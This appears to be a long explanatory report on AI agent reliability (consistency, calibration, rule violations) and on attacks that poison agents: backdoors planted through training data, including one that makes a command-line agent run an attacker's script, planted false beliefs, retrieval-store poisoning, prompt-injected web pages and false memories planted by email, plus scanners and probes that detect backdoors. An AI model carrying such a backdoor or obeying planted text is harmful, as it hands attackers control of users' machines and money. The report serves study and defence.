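Most agents handled failed tool calls and changed formats well, often keeping all of their normal accuracy. The test of failed calls was mild, though. The researchers' software interferes with one call in five, but according to the pseudocode in their appendix, it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one in ten interrupted calls, or 2% of all calls, would still fail. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in deployment, where a company may redesign a whole database.

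Rewording the requests lowered accuracy more. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. On average over the two benchmarks, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search and get the rest of the task wrong, whereas a reworded request to change a flight still leads to the same few tools.

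Some of this loss could come from the rewordings themselves. In a sample the researchers print, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer says that the bags are checked. That sample comes from a different setting than the main results, but GPT-4o could have lost details in the main results too. People typing in a hurry also leave out details, and a good agent would ask for them.

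Newer agents break far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 36% of its airline runs without a violation, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. The remaining violations, most often wrong amounts, can be serious. In the roughly five runs where GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity weight was 0.6, between medium and high. GPT-4o was also the judge here, and the researchers list its reliability as a limitation of their study.

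### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds on about 80% of the runs where it reports 80% confidence. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group runs by confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1.

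Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. AUROC measures this as the share of all pairs of one successful run and one failed run in which the successful run had the higher confidence. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which runs failed. Another agent might report 60% confidence whenever it succeeds and 50% whenever it fails. Its calibration is poor, but a clerk can find all the failures by checking every run marked 50%.

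Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, while discrimination had improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. The scores on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google show how far the two can diverge. These are for GAIA:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
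| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The newer model succeeds far more often and is better calibrated, but its confidence is much less useful for finding its mistakes.

Better calibration may not mean that an agent has become better at judging when it has failed. An agent that claimed 100% confidence on every run would have a calibration score equal to its accuracy, since the gap between its confidence and its success rate would be its failure rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration equals its accuracy to two decimal places on both benchmarks, so its calibration could have improved just because it failed less often, with no change in its confidence. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5, whose calibration on the airline tasks was 0.89 with an accuracy of 79.5%. Rabanser and colleagues credit the gains to better training after the main stage of learning, though they cannot see how the companies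 trained their models.

The researchers measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which they calculate as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It rewards both calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA. It would have scored about 0.84 if it had reported its average success rate of 79% every time, so that average was a better guide for users than its stated confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the airline tasks, compared with the 0.837 it would have scored by always reporting its average success rate.

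### Choosing which runs to check

Suppose the shop's agent does 1,000 runs and fails in 100 of them. The clerks have time to check 200 runs. Assume for now that they spot every failure in the runs they check. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to success, its 200 least confident runs will contain about 20 failures, the same as a random sample. If the agent is usually less confident when it fails, so that 80 of the 100 failures are among those 200 runs, the clerks will find 80.

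Calibration makes no difference to this, because the clerks need only the ranking of the runs by confidence. It matters if the shop sets a fixed rule, such as checking every run below 85% confidence, because an overconfident agent would then send the clerks too few runs.

The tracker's scores can give a rough idea of how current agents would do. If the confidence levels of successful runs and failed runs each follow a bell curve, with equal spread, the number of failures among the 200 least confident runs depends only on AUROC.

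| AUROC | Failures found by checking 200 of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 20 |
| 0.57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, airline tasks) | 27 |
| 0.72 (GPT-5.5, airline tasks) | 45 |
| 0.92 | 80 |

With GPT-5.5's discrimination, 55 failures would remain among the 800 unchecked runs, a failure rate of 7% compared with 10% before any checks. To find 80 of the failures, the clerks would have to check about 540 runs. The best average discrimination on the tracker is 0.75, at which 200 checks would find about half the failures. These figures are only a guide, because real confidence scores bunch at the top of the scale and don't follow neat curves. Rabanser and colleagues plotted how accuracy changed when they discarded the least confident airline runs. For most models, the result was no different from discarding runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

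Asking the agent for a number is the simplest way to get a confidence estimate. The researchers chose it because ordinary customers of the big AI companies can't inspect the models' internals. A company with more time and money could have a second model judge each run, or train a separate program to predict failure from records of past runs. These methods might be better at telling successful runs from failed ones, but the study did not test them.

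The shop could also run the agent several times on each request without letting it pay anything, and send any request that gets conflicting results to a clerk. Like voting, this would work well for the erratic agent and not at all for the steady one. GPT-5.5 falls in between. On its airline tasks, the method would have flagged the five with mixed results but missed two or three on which every run failed.

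In the Princeton experiment, the agent reports its confidence only after it has finished. A shop that used the same procedure would therefore have to hold refunds in a queue before issuing them, as it would for any review of finished output.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. They saw moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. After they added models from 2026, Princeton reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers think poor reliability will hold back the use of agents until developers work on it directly.

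Accuracy on the tracker rises from 17% for the weakest agent to 80% for the most accurate, while overall reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this gap comes from how the scores work. A very weak agent scores well on reliability because it fails most tasks every time, which counts as consistent, and rewording a task can't do much harm to an agent that would fail anyway. The weakest agent scores 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency. This leaves reliability little room to rise, and the increase from 0.69 to 0.87 removes more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

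In a summary for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents' reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than their accuracy. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Another objection is that work on reliability is redundant, because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as agents improve. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same accuracy can still differ greatly, one steady and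 the other erratic. For autonomous work with high stakes, they think the failure rate would have to fall to somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 before the pattern of failures stopped mattering.

GPT-5.5 completes more tasks reliably than GPT-5.2, but its results are only slightly more consistent. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, compared with 79.5% and 0.829 for GPT-5.5. Of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on only 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. An airline that wants its customers served correctly every time would consider that a large gain in reliability, and most of it came from higher accuracy. But the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five, and with so few tasks that difference could be due to chance.

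The evidence is also narrow, because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one harness for each. They name both as limitations and plan to test commercial harnesses such as Claude Code. The choice of harness can matter a great deal. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that on another of the group's tests, in which agents reproduce scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with the group's own harness. After correcting some grading errors, the group declared the test solved. That result concerns accuracy, but a harness that checks the agent's work or helps it recover from mistakes could well improve consistency too.

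Flaws in a benchmark can also look like flaws in an agent. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reliability was 0.74 on the original airline tasks and 0.81 on the verified ones. On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could read the correct answers in a file or on websites that host the benchmark. They also found that missing software made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version and still found the gap.

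Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so Rabanser and colleagues ran them with the provider's default settings. Only one of the six reasoning models in the study dates from 2024, so the newer models may have had more randomness in their runs than most of the older ones. This would make progress in consistency look slower than it was. The researchers also note that people who want the best results often use a higher temperature, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the study suggests.

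Some variation is harmless. A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and a refund agent can look up the order before the policy or the policy before the order. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any part of the score that doesn't suit their purpose. They would still score the order of actions for an agent whose work someone must audit, since a log is easier to check if the agent always works in the same order. Only the outcome matters to the shop's customers. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.78 for overall consistency and 0.86 for consistency of outcomes alone.

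## Poisoned training data

Testing a refund agent on enough requests will eventually reveal its accidental faults, but may never reveal a planted one, because the attacker can choose what triggers it. Suppose an attacker has taught the agent's model to approve any refund when the complaint contains a certain odd phrase. None of the shop's test requests contains the phrase, so the agent could pass every test, give the same result every time and still pay anyone who knows to include it.

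An attacker can plant such a fault by poisoning the data that the model learns from.

### Where outside material gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In training on human feedback, people say which of several answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of that kind. Developers call the later stages, after pretraining, "post-training".

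Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data. Post-training data is harder to reach, because companies usually select it themselves and keep it private. But *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often collect fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The paper cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples taught a model to treat chosen words as negative, and another in which researchers planted a backdoor through human preference data.

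Some attackers may want to plant a backdoor, such as the one that the odd phrase in the complaint triggers. Others may want to plant a false belief, which needs no special trigger. If a model has learned from planted articles that one brand of kettle cracks easily, the refund agent will be too quick to believe complaints about that brand. A third aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything or useless on some topic. These aims can overlap. In the best-known experiment, the backdoor only made the model write gibberish.

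### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, who published that experiment in October 2025, work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250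 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model right after pretraining.

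The researchers measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which is low for text that a model predicts well and high for random tokens. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in fully trained models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

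The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of each dataset.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

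### Why the number matters more than the percentage

If 250 poisoned documents are enough at any size, a larger dataset gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow. Larger datasets would protect larger models if an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, because a company that trained on 20 trillion tokens would be safe from anyone who couldn't place about 12 million such documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean data did not dilute the poison.

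The same pattern appeared in their other experiments. They took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. In fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A hundredfold increase in clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

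In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the dataset. It says an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. But one very long page may be a poor substitute for 250 pages scattered through the data. In the German experiments, models needed more poisoned samples when the samples were bunched together in the same batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the attack depends on the number of separate updates that include poisoned samples.

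### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor fades as the model keeps training on clean text. When the poisoning ended, the German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model worked almost every time. It weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. In another test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took a multiple of the clean training that the previous one took.

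Just after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. With training on clean data, they soon stopped doing so while the real trigger still often worked, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

Fine-tuning on clean examples was more effective. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

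That last exercise makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the exercise rewarded the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer can reward the opposite of misbehaviour it expects, such as helping with a crime, but is unlikely to do so for behaviour nobody at the company has thought of.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In the 250-document result, the poisoned models produced gibberish, which would be a nuisance in a deployed model but not a disaster. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, in which the poison gets into a real dataset and survives realistic post-training.

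In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and practice on real tasks. The poison was designed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

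Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any folder path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might well type on their own. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. By this measure, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the folder-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare-character trigger.

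The reported success rates are higher than a single user would experience because the measure allows 32 attempts. If every request carried the same risk, a 92.7% success rate would correspond to a chance of about 8% per attempt. If the risk varied between requests, the average would have to be higher to give the same result. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

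Post-training did nothing to remove the backdoor with the ordinary trigger. The success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. None of these stages penalised the planted command, whereas the German questions in Souly and colleagues' experiment directly trained away the planted behaviour, which may explain the different outcomes.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a separate set of command-line tasks without the trigger, no poisoned agent produced the malicious command.

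The attack required far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share of this dataset was about 500,000 short documents of roughly 200 tokens each. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests with the rare trigger. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is loose because the models, measures and later training differed, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Still, it suggests that training in a harmful action that survives post-training takes much more poisoned data than making a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger with fewer documents, and it might need far fewer.

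Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three small models. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work as the dataset grows.

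### How poison reaches a training set

Researchers found practical ways to poison training data before they knew how little poisoned data an attack needed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and described two weaknesses. Some datasets were only lists of web addresses from which each user downloaded the pages, so anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could change what later users received. Other datasets relied on periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, so a malicious edit made just before a copy was taken could enter the dataset even if a moderator removed it minutes later. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. As of 2023, Carlini's team knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

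Wikipedia is a tiny part of modern training data, and most of the rest comes from general copies of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could poison this material by posting comments on other people's pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the filters that developers of an open model had used. They did not post anything on live sites.

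About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated software could do.

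But the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of those documents. Real sites may also block automated posting in ways that an archived page does not reveal, and AI companies may filter more strictly than the one open pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. Their estimate shows that comments are a possible route into training data, but it is weaker evidence of what an attack would cost.

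### Planted beliefs

Planting a false belief in a model may be more useful to a propagandist or an advertiser than planting a backdoor, because the belief affects people whose prompts don't contain a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. They replaced a small part of its text with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That is one token in 100,000, about six times the share that 250 documents took up in the 13-billion-parameter model's data.

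Graf and colleagues planted opinions about companies in pretraining data, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the two names swapped. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this happened 52.5% of the time without poisoning, 63.7% when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and 71.5% when 0.1% was poisoned.

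Most of this bias disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations. At the 0.1% rate, the poison had shifted the model's preferences by 19 points, and only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Planted opinions faded more in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results diverge. Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies, so a belief about medicine or law might not fade in the same way.

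### Filters and checks on where text came from

Developers filter web text before training to remove spam, foreign languages and poor writing. Graf and colleagues' filters discarded 94.5% of the pages with planted comments but also 92.8% of comparable pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished the poisoned pages. Filtering still helps if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, since the attacker has to post about 18 times as many comments to get the same number through.

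Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study would probably not survive rewriting, because they contained long runs of random tokens. Hu and colleagues' best poison might survive, because it read like ordinary technical writing. They also tried documents that imitated conversations with an agent, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate to only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger. A filter could also spot these documents more easily.

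Provenance checks cover where a text came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues supplied a fix that lets the most popular downloading tool compare each file with a fingerprint recorded when the dataset was made. This stops an attacker from swapping the content later, but not from poisoning a page before the fingerprint is taken. For periodic copies of a site, they recommended copying pages in a random order or waiting long enough for moderators to undo malicious edits.

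Graf and colleagues propose that developers separate comments from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page over time. They did not measure how well any of this works.

Another option is to check what a model writes. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and its reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five alarms was false. The check works whatever the source of the error, but only in fields that have such a database.

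### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A company that downloads someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data, but it can examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that recur in these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the planted behaviour, so the scanner does not need to find the whole phrase.

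According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags as many as 20% of clean models could still raise no false alarms by chance. This uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters if poisoned models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would catch about nine poisoned models and raise about 50 false alarms.

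Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models. The scanner also works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. A vaguer backdoor may leave few traces to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 short texts that this model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested whether poisoned training data leaks out, but it did not use Microsoft's full method, which prompts the model in a particular way to make it leak.

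*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 models with known backdoors, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so that others can test tools for detecting backdoors. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found one. Instead, they kept finding generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model obey harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the true trigger among the candidates. A defender would have to guess the trigger, and there are 576 million possible pairs of those tokens alone.

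Detectors that monitor a model while it runs do not need to find the trigger in advance. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt. Anthropic's researchers tested it on "sleeper agents", models in which they had planted backdoors. It separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with an AUROC above 0.99, even when built from one pair of examples unrelated to the trigger. An attacker who knew about the detector might be able to train a backdoor that avoids it. A developer who can recognise a trigger may also still be unable to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the planted behaviour, although suppressing certain other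 features did stop it.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to request the malicious command before the harness can run it, so a fixed rule, a classifier or a person can block the request. A planted belief is harder to catch this way. If the refund agent has been trained to believe that one brand of kettle always cracks, it will request ordinary refunds for ordinary amounts, and a clerk who approves them one by one may see nothing wrong.

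## False or planted material in what an agent looks up and remembers

An attacker can make the refund agent act as if one brand of kettle always cracks by planting a false page in the shop's files, on the web or in the agent's own notes. The page can have the same effect as tampering with the model's training data, and it starts working as soon as the agent reads it.

### How an agent looks things up and remembers

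A retrieval store is a collection of documents, such as a shop's policies and product manuals. A program called an encoder turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question Q arrives, the encoder does the same to the question, and the system scores every document T:

score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and documents, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The system then adds the k highest-scoring documents (k is often five) to the model's input. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the score reflects only how relevant a document is to the question, a false document can score as high as a true one.

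With web search, a search engine picks the pages, and strangers write most of them. Long-term memory holds notes an agent keeps from one session (a single conversation or task) to the next. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores its notes in plain text files and loads the main ones at the start of every session, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026). Other systems search their notes much as they would a retrieval store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that agents retrieve such notes without checking where they came from.

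Whichever route it takes, the text changes only the model's input, not its parameters. An operator who can find every copy of the text can therefore undo the damage by deleting them, which is much easier than retraining a poisoned model.

### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

With a fake product review, it is hard to distinguish misinforming an agent from telling it what to do. Suppose the review reads, "Two other kettles cracked on me, so skip them and buy this one." This tells the reader what to do, but reviews normally give advice. If a shopping agent weighs the review as evidence and then orders the kettle, it has reasoned properly from false information.

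A better test than grammar is whether the agent's action would have been right if the writer had been honest. Buying the kettle would have passed this test, because an honest review would have made it a reasonable choice. But if the writer instructed any assistant reading the page to list this kettle first and ignore the rest, the agent would be wrong to obey even if the writer sincerely loved the kettle, because a stranger has no authority over the agent.

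Planted text may work better when it doesn't give the model instructions. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, asked two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, for ranked recommendations such as a traveller might want. They saved the web pages that each model found, edited one to promote a chosen business, and gave the model the same pages again in the same order. In each trial, an attacking model used one of 23 techniques and had up to 20 attempts. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again about 80% of the time in fresh sessions. Ready-made lists and plain claims about the business's rank generally worked better than direct instructions. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss such lists and claims.

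The model always received the edited page in this experiment, but a live search might have dropped it. Caville and colleagues also cite research in which one seller's gains from such edits could disappear once several competitors did the same.

### Poisoned document stores

The best-known experiment on retrieval poisoning, reported in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now obsolete. The researchers chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. For each question, they added five short false passages to a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each false passage had to score highly enough for the system to retrieve it and had to lead the model to the wrong answer. GPT-4 gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions.

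Five passages are about 0.0002% of that store, but the system showed the model only five passages per question. About 96% of these were planted, so the model had almost nothing true to compare them with. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that such attacks work only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved texts, but later researchers found attacks that need just one document.

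Zou and colleagues also planted direct commands to give the wrong answer. With Google's PaLM 2, the commands succeeded on 62% of questions and the false passages on 97%. The commands did worse partly because the system retrieved them less often.

An outdated document can mislead an agent even if nobody planted it, as when an employee forgets to take down last year's refund terms. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the right answer had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and then showed it an outdated document. This turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When they also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

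Better models can also be misled by what they look up. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that the model had got right without it. The refund agent is even more vulnerable, because its model never learned the shop's policy and has no correct answer of its own to fall back on.

### A false memory in later sessions

A false or planted document affects an agent when a question retrieves it, while a false or planted memory can affect tasks unrelated to the page or email it came from.

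In an early demonstration, *AgentPoison* (2024), researchers put malicious records directly into an agent's memory or document store and designed a trigger phrase that made the agent retrieve them. They reported an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. MINJA, from 2025, does not need direct access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes how its carefully written prompts trick an agent into carrying out a malicious plan and then saving it for reuse. MINJA's researchers got more than 95% of their false records stored, though TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cautions that they worked under idealised conditions.

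Newer attacks need only one email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presents MemGhost, a program that writes emails designed to plant a false memory in a personal agent. One planted claim, The Hacker News reports, was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the claim, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it in a later session.

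| Agent and model | Agent working in the background | User reading the replies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

These rates come from 56 test cases. Simple handwritten attempts to make the agents secretly store the same claims failed every time on both models, so an evaluation that used only those attempts would have made both agents look safe. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, but a spam filter might have stopped it earlier. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days that July, very likely referring to MemGhost.

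In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put invented facts about users in documents and web pages. GPT-5.5 saved them to memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. When an assistant later retrieved one of these facts, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

### How the memory system changes the damage

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the software that manages an agent's memory. They added one malicious text to a single tool result in the agent's first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. They used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with each of five memory systems. The last column below gives results for texts that another model had refined against the memory system being tested.

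| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks for which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | The same, with a refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Graphiti stored the malicious text almost every time but seldom retrieved it. In one banking run the researchers inspected, it had kept the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the text out. Mem0 often failed to store the text, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

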